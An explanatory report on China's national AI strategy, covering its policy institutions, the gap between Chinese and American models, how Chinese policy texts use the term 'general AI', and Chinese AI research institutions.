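# China's National AI Strategy, Its Research Institutions and the Goal of Artificial General Intelligence

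## How China plans AI, and where its models stand

China's national AI strategy is the set of plans, guidance and rules through which the Communist Party and the government steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. It took its present form on 20 July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan with the goal of making the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Artificial general intelligence takes up very little space in the official texts, although foreign commentators often describe the strategy as a race to achieve it. The current five-year plan commits the state to "explore" it, as the China analyst Paul Triolo noted in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on that plan.

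### The terms

Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as recognizing faces at a station gate. The 2017 plan described China as already leading the world in voice and visual recognition. A large model, by contrast, is a general-purpose model trained on very large amounts of data. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, can draft a letter, translate it and correct a computer program, though it was not built specifically for any of those tasks.

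Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most or all cognitive tasks. A single system could, for example, do the work of a tax lawyer, a structural engineer and a schoolteacher about as well as people in those jobs. Superintelligence would far exceed people across the same range, so a program that beats every human player only at Go does not qualify. The Chinese policy term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, or "general AI", can mean AGI or merely AI that is not built for a single task.

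Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. It estimates that the Beijing company Moonshot AI used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, a little over a quarter as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 still scores much higher on Epoch's index of capabilities (148 points against 126), so better methods can make up for a good deal of missing compute.

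A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the parameters it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code, and classes the main Chinese families (Kimi, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM) as open-weight. Chinese officials use "open source" more loosely, and the government's work report of March 2026 credits Chinese large models with leading the world's "open-source AI ecosystem".

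### Who makes the policy

The Party sets national priorities through its general secretary, Xi Jinping, and the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior leaders. Two Party commissions pass those decisions on to the ministries: the Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. The Politburo also holds study sessions, at which an expert lectures and Xi then speaks. Lower-level officials quote his speech for years afterwards to justify budgets.

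The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, runs the government and issues the national AI plans. Four bodies below it do most of the work:

- The National Development and Reform Commission drafts the five-year plans and coordinates AI Plus, the initiative to put AI to use throughout the economy, public services and government.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology looks after chips, robots, technical standards and the firms that make them.
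- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and, since 2023, has also served as the working office of the Party's science commission.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, which shares its staff with the Party's cyberspace commission, regulates online services and has the largest say in whether a chatbot may open to the public.

Provinces and cities control much of the money for AI. Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen and Hangzhou run investment funds, support data centres and offer model companies cheap premises. Xi visited one such site, Shanghai's Mosu Space incubator for large-model companies, four days after the Politburo's 2025 study session on AI.

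Companies have no formal seat in this structure. But Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted in DigiChina's forum that the 2026 five-year plan promises firms a larger part in national decisions on major technology, and gives leading firms more freedom to choose technical routes on state-funded projects. Murphy reads this as an admission that too many Chinese discoveries happen in state institutes and universities that have little contact with the firms able to sell them.

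### What the documents bind officials to do

Chinese officials rank documents by who issued them, but this ranking doesn't match the documents' legal force, which often confuses foreign readers. The highest-ranking documents create almost no enforceable duties for anyone outside government, while a lower-ranking ministry rule can force a product off the market.

The five-year plan ranks highest among China's plans. The Party's Central Committee recommends its content, the State Council drafts it, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, votes on it. Since 2006 planners have labelled each headline target "binding" or "expected". Governments must meet binding targets, and a shortfall counts against the officials responsible. For expected targets, governments need only create favourable conditions. Binding targets have mostly concerned emissions, grain and energy. The passages on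 AI consist largely of instructions to "accelerate", "support" or "explore", which require officials to show activity without specifying a result.

State Council plans and opinions come next. An "opinion" (*yijian*) is an instruction to every ministry and provincial government, each of which is expected to write its own implementation plan, name an office to carry it out and account for progress. Officials' superiors enforce it through appraisals and promotions. Courts do not enforce it, and a private company that ignores it breaks no law.

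Ministry measures (*banfa*) rank lower but have more effect, because they bind companies as well as officials. The main example is the interim measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies put into force in August 2023. Under them, a firm whose public chatbot could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator, which must handle the filings and act on violations.

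Local measures bind the departments of the province or city that issues them and may not contradict national rules. Many are financial, such as the vouchers several cities give firms to cover part of their compute bills.

Soft targets can still change what local governments do, because officials compete to be seen delivering them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described in DigiChina's forum how local governments had raced to build data centres to hit digitalisation targets, often with no regard for grid capacity or actual demand. A state-backed think tank puts the utilisation of Chinese cloud computing at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. To address this, the 2026 plan gives the central authorities more control over where capacity goes. The wording of a plan is therefore good evidence of where officials will direct effort, but poor evidence of the results.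 *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, traces many claims of a Chinese lead in the American debate to people who mistook the ambitions in central policy documents for capabilities.

### The main dates

The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, the only frontier technology to have come up twice, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程*, 2026).

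- 20 July 2017: The State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030.
- 31 October 2018: At the Politburo's first study session on AI, Xi called it a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that it pulls other industries along behind it.
- 25 April 2025: At the second session Xi asked for self-reliance in high-end chips and basic software, a focus on applications, and use of the "new whole-nation system", the state's method of combining government, laboratories, universities and firms to reach a priority technology.
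- 26 August 2025: The State Council issued its Opinions on the AI Plus initiative, which instruct ministries and provinces to spread AI through the economy and society.
- 5 March 2026: The government released the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, as the National People's Congress opened. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in it, against six in the plan of 2021.

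The 2017 plan set out its goals in three dated steps:

| By | Standing of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced world levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws and ethical norms; ability to assess and control AI security |
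| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications; the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws, norms and policies |

The 2017 plan's only numerical targets are sums of money. It sets no test for "world-leading", so officials can declare that goal met whenever they like, and they have begun to. In March 2026 the state planning body reported that China "now leads the world" in research and application in fields including AI, according to CNA's *China's new five-year plan calls for AI throughout its economy, tech breakthroughs*. The 2017 plan was more candid about China's starting point, listing basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips among the areas where it lagged developed countries.

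### The state of play in December 2026

Four companies make the strongest Chinese large models: Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which now trades abroad as Z.ai. Associated Press, in *As the World Debates the Risks of AI, China Closes the* (2026), named the same four in September. Tencent and Xiaomi also release capable models, and ByteDance runs the popular chatbot Doubao. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks first among Chinese models on most tests. Alibaba launched its newest rival, Qwen4-Max, in November without releasing the weights, and says it beats both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at coding, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. User votes partly support this claim. In Arena's blind votes in late November, Qwen4-Max ranked ninth for building web pages, the highest of any Chinese model. The best Chinese model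 on Arena's overall list, the older Kimi K3, ranked only 22nd, according to IT之家's weekly *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

The best public Chinese models trail the best public American ones by about three to eight months, depending on the test. The most recent estimate is also the smallest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points on a long-run index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights a month before, and it grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, so any single figure depends on the date. The method also excludes unreleased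 models, and American companies may have reached these scores well before they released anything. China leads among open-weight models; the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier.

Data covering longer periods show a wider gap. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 every model at the frontier was American, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average and never less than four. It put the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, four months behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026. The gap is larger in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. An April evaluation by the American standards agency NIST, summarised by the Russian business site Инк (2026), placed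 DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

The measured gap between the best model and the best open-weight one depends heavily on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its main index on 27 October, the gap grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on a set of very hard expert questions where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, and 34% on scientific research tasks where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but it beat every other model on one benchmark of command-line work. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index. Chinese developers may have tuned their models to the older public tests, or the new tests may be hard enough to separate models that used to score close together near the top. The scores fit either explanation. By late November the gap had grown to 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi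 at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Some analysts see near-parity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) judged that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in the autumn, down from 15% earlier in the year. That figure comes from a single benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. An October version of the same DeepSeek model is 26 points behind the leader on the new Artificial Analysis index. The broader indexes deserve more weight, because a small difference on one test can hide months of progress if the leading models have little room left to improve on it.

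Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Chinese models' lag behind American ones could reach nine months, because Washington has made it harder for Chinese firms to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies have made it harder to train other models on their models' outputs. This is a forecast, and no test this year has yet measured a gap that wide. The shortage of compute behind the forecast is real. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

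## What "general AI" means in Chinese policy texts

Whether the Chinese state has made AGI a goal depends first on how one translates 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The term joins 通用, "general" or "for common use", to the ordinary Chinese words for "artificial intelligence". Heide's GovAI commentary *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three English translations, chosen according to context: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The first usually means a machine that matches human abilities, while the third would cover chatbots already in use.

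### Two readings and a test

Some Chinese scholars see the same split. In a paper on the character 通, Yan Hongxiu separates people who use it to mean "not confined to one field" from people who use it to mean "like human intelligence". The first group wants performance across every domain, while the second must account for human intelligence as a whole and, in Yan's view, human biology. Liu Yongmou finds that technical writers share neither a definition of general AI nor a way to measure it, and warns policymakers to weigh the competing uses carefully.

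William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology consider it settled that 通用人工智能 means AGI. In an interview with Kuo, *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, they explain that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 as the Chinese name for the same concept. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he feared people would misread "GAI". Hannas and Chang say their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. Research papers support this. For example, *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) glosses the Chinese term as "Artificial general intelligence, AGI".

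Translating the Chinese term as "AGI" does not always make its meaning clear, because Chinese writers also use "AGI" loosely. On 28 April 2023, the day the Politburo first endorsed general AI, a Chinese securities firm translated the term as "AGI" in a note to investors and defined it as machines that think like people and do many kinds of work. The firm then applied the term more broadly, recommending seven lines of business that included smart cars, smart home appliances and smart care for the elderly.

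Five years earlier nobody had much need to choose between the two readings, because no machine was general in either sense. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) contains a lecture that Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision researcher and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave to the standing committee of the national legislature. Tan divided the field into specialised AI, which works within one domain, and general AI, which was "still in its starting phase", and gave the human brain as an example of a general system. Tan described all-round human-level intelligence as the field's "grand ultimate goal", but added that unrealistic goals had caused several of its past slumps. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could draft, translate and write computer code without matching people in every area, so it began to matter which sense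 an official had in mind.

The wording of a policy text helps to show what "general AI" means in it. If the text refers to human-level ability, the term means AGI. If it describes general AI as a break from existing systems that needs a different route, AGI is the more likely meaning, but not certain. If it covers only models that do many tasks, in terms that would fit products already on sale, "general-purpose AI" is the better translation.

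The second question needs a strict test, because Chinese officials describe AI of every kind as revolutionary. In the lecture, Tan credited AI with driving "a new round" of scientific and industrial revolution when its best achievements were in recognising faces and speech, so that slogan can't count as evidence of a break.

### The 2017 plan

The New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 includes the phrase 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 in a list of topics for basic research. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* translates it as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The phrase does not mention human ability, and "data-driven" describes the machine learning that researchers were already doing. The phrase easily fits a mathematical theory of systems that learn many tasks. It could also refer to a theory of AGI, but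 the reader has to assume that meaning.

Jamestown, an American think tank, reads the phrase alongside the plan's call for AI with 强泛化能力 ("strong generalization capabilities") and concludes that the state had made "generalizable intelligence" a core research target. This inference relies on a similarity of wording. In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on data that were not in the training set, so a narrow AI system, such as a face-recognition program that copes with bad lighting, can also generalise well.

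One article takes the opposite view, denying in its title that the 2017 plan made AGI a goal. A respondent to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cited the article and said it argues that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation. That looks right for the 2017 wording. But the respondent called the term in general ambiguous and dependent on context, and advised against drawing conclusions from a machine translation.

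### The Politburo in April 2023

The Politburo mentioned general AI in one sentence of its readout of 28 April 2023: 要重视通用人工智能发展, roughly "importance should be attached to the development of general AI", followed by clauses on building an innovation ecosystem and guarding against risk. Heide notes that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted general AI. The meeting was a regular review of the economy, and ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK'S S&T Policy Renaissance* shows that the surrounding passage dealt with industrial policy, including China's advantage in new-energy vehicles.

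On its own, the sentence tells officials to take general AI seriously but answers none of the three questions. Later explanations in the state press lean towards the general-purpose reading. Heide reports that the government-run newspaper *Economic Daily* quoted the Politburo's line and defined general AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". "Universality" fits the many-tasks reading. Autonomy and creativity go rather beyond what a 2023 chatbot could offer, but the definition sets no level for either and doesn't mention human ability.

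In late June the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran a commentary predicting that general AI would become "an important driving force in the new wave of technological revolution and industrial transformation", as the South China Morning Post translated it. That is a stock slogan, but the commentary's examples are more informative: daily office work, biopharmaceuticals, remote sensing and meteorology. None of these uses requires a machine that can do everything a person can. The same month a vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, spoke of the "opportunities and challenges" that the development of general AI was bringing, and treated it as something already under way. CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* (2023) translates the speech.

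Chinese leaders had much more explicit wording available. *AI proposals at Two Sessions* reports that in March 2023 Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, submitted a proposal on AGI to the country's top political advisory body. He wanted the state to raise AGI to the status of a contemporary "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the crash programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. The readout of the Politburo's April meeting contains no such comparison, and neither does the 2026 five-year plan.

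### Beijing and Shanghai

Beijing's city government responded within weeks, in May 2023, with 北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施, "several measures for promoting the innovation and development of general AI in Beijing". The measures mostly concern large models, covering pooled computing power, shared training data, evaluation, and uses in medicine, finance and government. A companion document set out an "industry innovation partnership" for general AI. According to Heide, the partners included Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing centre for compute, and nine initial members for data. A city can organise an industry only around something that firms already make, so "general AI" in both documents seems to mean general-purpose AI.

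One passage, however, suggests a broader meaning. It calls for 探索通用人工智能新路径, "exploring new paths toward AGI" in Jamestown's rendering, through embodied AI (systems that act through a body) and brain-inspired AI. The city would not need new paths to general AI if the term simply meant large models. Heide reads this part as support for "alternative paradigms", which fits Beijing's usage. Large models are one route and embodied and brain-inspired systems are others, though nobody has written down what they lead to. The measures therefore meet the standard set by the second question in this clause but almost nowhere else. Jamestown calls them the first systematic local document to treat AGI as an achievable policy objective, which is a fair description of the clause but overstates what the document as a whole does.

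Other places used the term even more loosely. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" that drew more than 120 enterprises. Anhui province helped to host a similar national contest, with over 300 teams, under its own three-year plan for general AI. The organisers were evidently using the term for existing AI, since AGI did not exist in 2023, though Jamestown counts both contests as steps towards AGI.

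Shanghai's notice of April 2025 is less clear about what it means by general AI. Jamestown translates its title as a notice on "New Generation AGI Innovation 'Challenge and Leadership' Work". The last phrase is probably 揭榜挂帅, a scheme in which the state posts a research problem and teams compete to solve it. The notice lists embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of general AI. "New generation" and the absence of ordinary chatbots from the list suggest that the city was aiming beyond existing large models. Yet scientific intelligence, which means AI for research, is an application, and group intelligence, in which swarms of machines cooperate, need not resemble a person. The common feature of the branches is that they are at the frontier of AI.

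The term had already been used this broadly in Shanghai. *通用人工智能周刊【第2期】* (2023), a weekly on general AI from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association, cited the Politburo's line as the reason for its publication and was to cover large models, brain-inspired AI, embodied AI and general agents driven by "value and causality". Researchers in any of these fields could apply for "general AI" funding without agreeing on what the term meant.

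### The Five-Year Plan of 2026

The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) uses the term "general AI" once, in its chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. The sentence encourages work on multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence, and ends with the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI".

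The best argument for the general-purpose reading is the plan's own vocabulary. The next sentence calls for the joint development of general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models (行业专用模型). A box on frontier science likewise pairs universal (通用) quantum computers with specialised (专用) ones. In both places 通用 means "not specialised", and in the quantum example it has nothing to do with matching human abilities.

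But the neighbouring sentence can also support the AGI reading. A few words later, the drafters used 通用大模型 for existing general-purpose systems, which were to be developed and put to work now. They used a different name for the technology whose paths were still to be explored, most likely because they meant a stage beyond today's large models. This is therefore the strongest of the national texts on the second question. It doesn't address the first, since it neither mentions human-level ability nor defines general AI.

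The second relevant passage is in the box on frontier science, where one item commits the state to 构建类脑通用智能系统, "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is a much firmer verb than "explore", and a system modelled on the brain is closer to human intelligence than anything in the chapter on algorithms. Tan's lecture had used the brain as its example of general intelligence. But the phrase comes at the end of an item on brain science, after the prevention and treatment of brain diseases. The plan also does not specify what the system should be able to do, and a brain-inspired system could still fall far short of human abilities. The box's separate item on AI covers chips, basic software, model architecture, interpretable algorithms and security, but does not mention general AI.

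### One sentence, several translations

English versions of these sentences differ in strength as well as terminology. South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* and The Star's *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) both used "AGI" or its full form for the Politburo's term, while Heide kept the Chinese word order. The fullest English text of the 2026 plan is EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, produced by a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform.

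| Chinese | English version | Translator | Effect of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 要重视通用人工智能发展 (2023) | "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence" | Heide | Leaves both readings open |
| Same | "should attach importance to the development of artificial general intelligence" | The Star | Chooses AGI |
| Same | "pay attention to the development of AGI" | South China Morning Post | Chooses AGI, but weakens the instruction |
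| 探索通用人工智能发展路径 (2026) | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" | LessWrong post | General AI may already be developing |
| Same | "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" | EUCLERA | General AI becomes a destination; "actively" is an addition |

The preposition in the last two rows matters more than the argument over "AGI". The Chinese phrase has no preposition and only strings together "general AI", "development" and "paths". "Paths *for*" suggests that general AI exists and needs direction, while "pathways *towards*" suggests that the country has yet to reach it. Jamestown also made the second choice in translating Beijing's measures. EUCLERA translated 通用 as "general" in this sentence and "general-purpose" in the next. That is a defensible reading of the passage, but English readers can't see that the drafters repeated the word.

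### AI Plus and the claim of a first

Jamestown argues that the State Council's AI Plus Opinions of August 2025 "codified AGI-linked targets" and tied them to milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. The Opinions appear not to contain the term 通用人工智能. Jamestown quotes nine phrases from them, on subjects such as scientific large models, intelligent agents, "AI-native enterprises" and an "intelligent economy", and none includes the term. Jamestown's analyst makes the link to AGI by treating agents and large models as early forms of it, and in one place calls them "AGI-adjacent". Someone who already thinks that large models lead to AGI may accept that step, but the claim is wrong as a description of what the State Council wrote.

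Jamestown makes the same mistake about a June 2025 ministry meeting, whose readout called for coordinated planning of 通用大模型和行业专用大模型 (general-purpose and industry-specific large models). It concludes that AGI had entered "the operating system of national industrial strategy", but the readout uses the same pairing as the five-year plan, and that pairing concerns factories.

The term 通用人工智能 (AGI) entered a State Council plan in 2017, a Politburo readout in April 2023 and a five-year plan in 2026. The 2026 plan therefore seems to be the first five-year plan to mention AGI, but it is not the first major national document to do so, since the 2017 plan is the founding document of China's AI strategy. Some readers thought it was, and a LessWrong post presented it that way until a reply pointed out that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Jamestown is inconsistent on this point. It quotes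 the 2017 phrase containing 通用人工智能, but later states that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term.

The post argued that the higher rank mattered because five-year plans feed into the criteria for promoting provincial leaders and so draw state resources. This has some merit, but a province could satisfy an instruction to explore by holding another competition.

### What the wording can prove

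A plan's verbs show how much its drafters were willing to promise. The 2026 plan commits the state to *develop* a fault-tolerant universal quantum computer, to *build* half a million advanced 5G base stations, and to bring nuclear capacity to about 110 gigawatts. It commits only to *study* the case for building very large AI computing clusters. The plan's verb for general AI is *explore*, which it also uses for spring and autumn school holidays. This is fairly good evidence that by March 2026 the leadership had not publicly ordered a crash programme to build AGI, though Zhu's 2023 proposal shows that they had heard the case for one.

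The wording is much weaker evidence of what leaders want. Officials can hope for AGI and still write "explore", because they doubt that anyone knows how to achieve it, or because they do not want to promise something they might fail to deliver. Tan gave the legislature the second reason in 2018. Officials may also prefer a vague term because it lets large-model companies, robotics laboratories and brain scientists all work under one heading. Public documents would not reveal a secret programme, and they contain little about the aims of private firms, whose executives often talk openly about AGI.

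Even where "general-purpose AI" is the better translation, the wording doesn't show that Beijing is indifferent to AGI. A government that funds large models, agents and brain-inspired systems may get closer to AGI whatever it calls them. Jamestown's wider argument, that Beijing pursues frontier research and broad deployment together, depends on evidence from budgets, compute and the institutions' work, not on the translation.

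An implementing document would settle the matter on paper if it defined general AI by a test of ability, set a date, or made a named body responsible for delivering it. None of the national or local texts here contains such a definition. The LessWrong post predicted that more concrete documents would follow the plan within months.

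## The research institutions and what each contributes

No named body is responsible for general AI, and dozens of laboratories, universities and companies share the work. They differ in who funds them, who appoints their leaders and how freely they can choose what to study. Their names are a poor guide to these differences. For instance, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is not part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

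### Five kinds of institution

| Kind | Who pays | Who picks the head | What it may decide for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory | Central government, often with the host city | Central authorities | How to carry out the missions that the state assigns |
| Institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Central government through the Academy, plus research grants | The Academy | Topics within its field; posts and pay mostly follow state rules |
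| University | Education ministry or province, plus grants and fees | At the top universities, the Party's central leadership | Professors choose topics, within what grants will fund |
| New-type R&D institution | Usually a city, with firms and universities | A board that includes the funders | Topics, teams, hiring and pay |
| Company laboratory | Investors and customers | Management | Nearly everything, within the rules on products and data |

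A national laboratory is a large organisation with a mission set by the central government. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, directed by the computer scientist Gao Wen, is a well-known one in AI. "National *key* laboratory" is a lesser title that the state awards, with funding, to a group inside an existing university, institute or company.

The Academy's institutes and the universities are all legally "public institutions". According to a translator's note to the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019), government departments create and lead these bodies and usually pay for some or all of their work, but their staff are not civil servants.

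The ministry's guidelines describe the new-type institution as an independent legal entity with several funders. It can register as a private non-profit, a public institution or a company, so the term refers to how a laboratory is run, not its legal form. Funders, outside experts and the institution's own representatives sit on a board, which chooses the president or director. The institution sets its own research topics, moves people and equipment between teams, recruits openly and pays market salaries. Its scientists may receive shares or part of the income from their inventions.

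These freedoms have limits. Every new-type institution must have a Party organisation. A non-profit one may not pay dividends to its funders, and whoever sets up an institution is responsible for it and can dissolve it. The preface to the English translation calls such institutions "not state-run", which is formally true of many of them but misleading where a city government is the main funder.

Beijing has ten new-type R&D institutions, according to the municipal government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026). The first was a biology institute, and the others work in fields that include quantum technology, AI and brain science. The city offers them long-term funding and evaluates them at widely spaced milestones. As proof that this model works, the city cites the more than 340 papers that Beijing researchers published in leading journals such as *Cell*, *Nature*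 and *Science* in 2025, about half the national total. But that figure covers every research team in the city, including those at old-style universities and Academy institutes, so it proves very little about the ten institutions.

### The new whole-nation system

China built its atomic bomb by ordering scientists and factories to work on it. In the new whole-nation system, the central authorities still choose the targets, but they fund much of the work through competition. Ministries post problems for open bidding. They also fund several teams on the same problem and compare their progress, a method officials call "horse racing". The 15th Five-Year Plan, in EUCLERA's translation, adds prizes, subsidies paid only after a result, and a special mechanism for assigning scientists to major tasks.

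The plan reserves its strongest language, a promise of "unconventional measures," for integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI comes in the next section, among the scientific frontiers, where the plan promises "strategic technology deployment" and practical application. The strongest commitments therefore go to the chips and software that AI runs on, which Xi also emphasized in his April 2025 speech to the Politburo.

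The plan gives each kind of institution a different job:

- National laboratories lead the major national research tasks and try out new ways of organising research.
- National research institutions, which include the Academy's institutes, are to go through a faster restructuring, with management rules that match their duties.
- Leading universities are the "main force for basic research" and train the next generation of scientists.
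- Leading technology firms gather resources and build up the industries around them.

These four make up what the plan calls the "national strategic science and technology forces". New-type institutions are outside that group, and the plan has one sentence on them, which says their development will be "encouraged and regulated".

Shanghai's rules illustrate what "regulated" involves. 上海市科学技术委员会's *关于组织开展2026年度新型研发机构备案工作的通知* (2026), a notice from the city's science commission, invited institutions with non-state founders to register in March. Applicants had to document their public research purpose, spending, staff, equipment and management rules. District officials checked the files, the commission reviewed them, and the public could object to the provisional list. Officials have good reason to check, because new-type institutions can qualify for tax relief and apply for state research programmes,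 benefits that appeal to firms that do little research.

These institutions also have a governance problem that registration won't solve. Han Fengqin, Li Qiuyue and Chen Yaping (2026) studied the internal governance of six such institutions in China and abroad, and describe many interested parties, blurred boundaries and shifting goals. Board members from a city, two universities and five companies may agree to work on AI but disagree about most other things.

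Firms gain the most from the plan. Besides the freedom over technical routes that Murphy noted, a company that leads a state project will have more say over which partners take part and how to divide the money. An institute that wants a share of the project may have to persuade that company.

This makes it hard to accept a strong reading of the whole-nation system. Johnson (2025), in a Jamestown Foundation paper on AGI, argues that the system mobilises state institutions, elite laboratories and firms "in concert". They share targets and some public money, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu compete for the same customers and engineers, and horse racing deliberately sets teams against each other. Johnson's claim would need evidence of pooled chips or of a common assignment to build general AI, and the plan contains neither.

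The Chinese Academy of Sciences is planning beyond the end of the five-year plan. In its policy journal, the Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026), a working group on AI set out 20 fundamental scientific problems in the field "toward 2035". The five-year plan also includes an early launch of major national science projects for 2035, and the Academy is well placed to win them because it has already defined the problems. However, the list doesn't allocate money or people. The Academy's more immediate programme is using AI as a tool for science. 环球网, a state-run news site, reports that a joint team from the Academy has built a research platform called Panshi ("bedrock") for use in astrophysics, energy materials and mechanics.

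### Four institutions

**Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI).** BIGAI opened in 2020 with state backing under Zhu Songchun, who had spent 18 years running a computer-vision and robotics centre at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). According to a profile by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), its recruits include about 30 leading scientists from top American and British universities. BIGAI follows an approach Zhu calls "small data, big task", which draws on the study of human cognition, and has chosen not to build very large language models. In October 2022 it began hosting the country's only National Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence. Zhu is also chief scientist of an institute that Peking University and the city of Wuhan set up that year to apply such research.

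**Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).** BAAI was founded in November 2018. According to LabIndex's *BAAI*, it is legally a private non-profit supported by the city and its Haidian district, and its founding members include Baidu, ByteDance, Xiaomi, Meituan and Megvii. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* says it was meant to be an experimental hub between universities and companies, with government money and data. For a time it was the country's most prominent model builder. In June 2021 it released Wudao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3.

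BAAI has since changed direction. *2026北京智源大会开幕* (雷峰网, 2026) describes a move from Wudao to a new family called Wujie, which links AI with the physical world and the life sciences. 高 (2026) lists the models that BAAI released at its annual conference this June. Brainμ 1.0 is trained on neuroscience recordings to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models are. OpenComplex 2.5 is for drug discovery and models proteins that have no fixed shape. Physis-v0.1 is a world model, which learns how physical scenes change when something acts on them. BAAI calls two of the three the first of their kind in the world.

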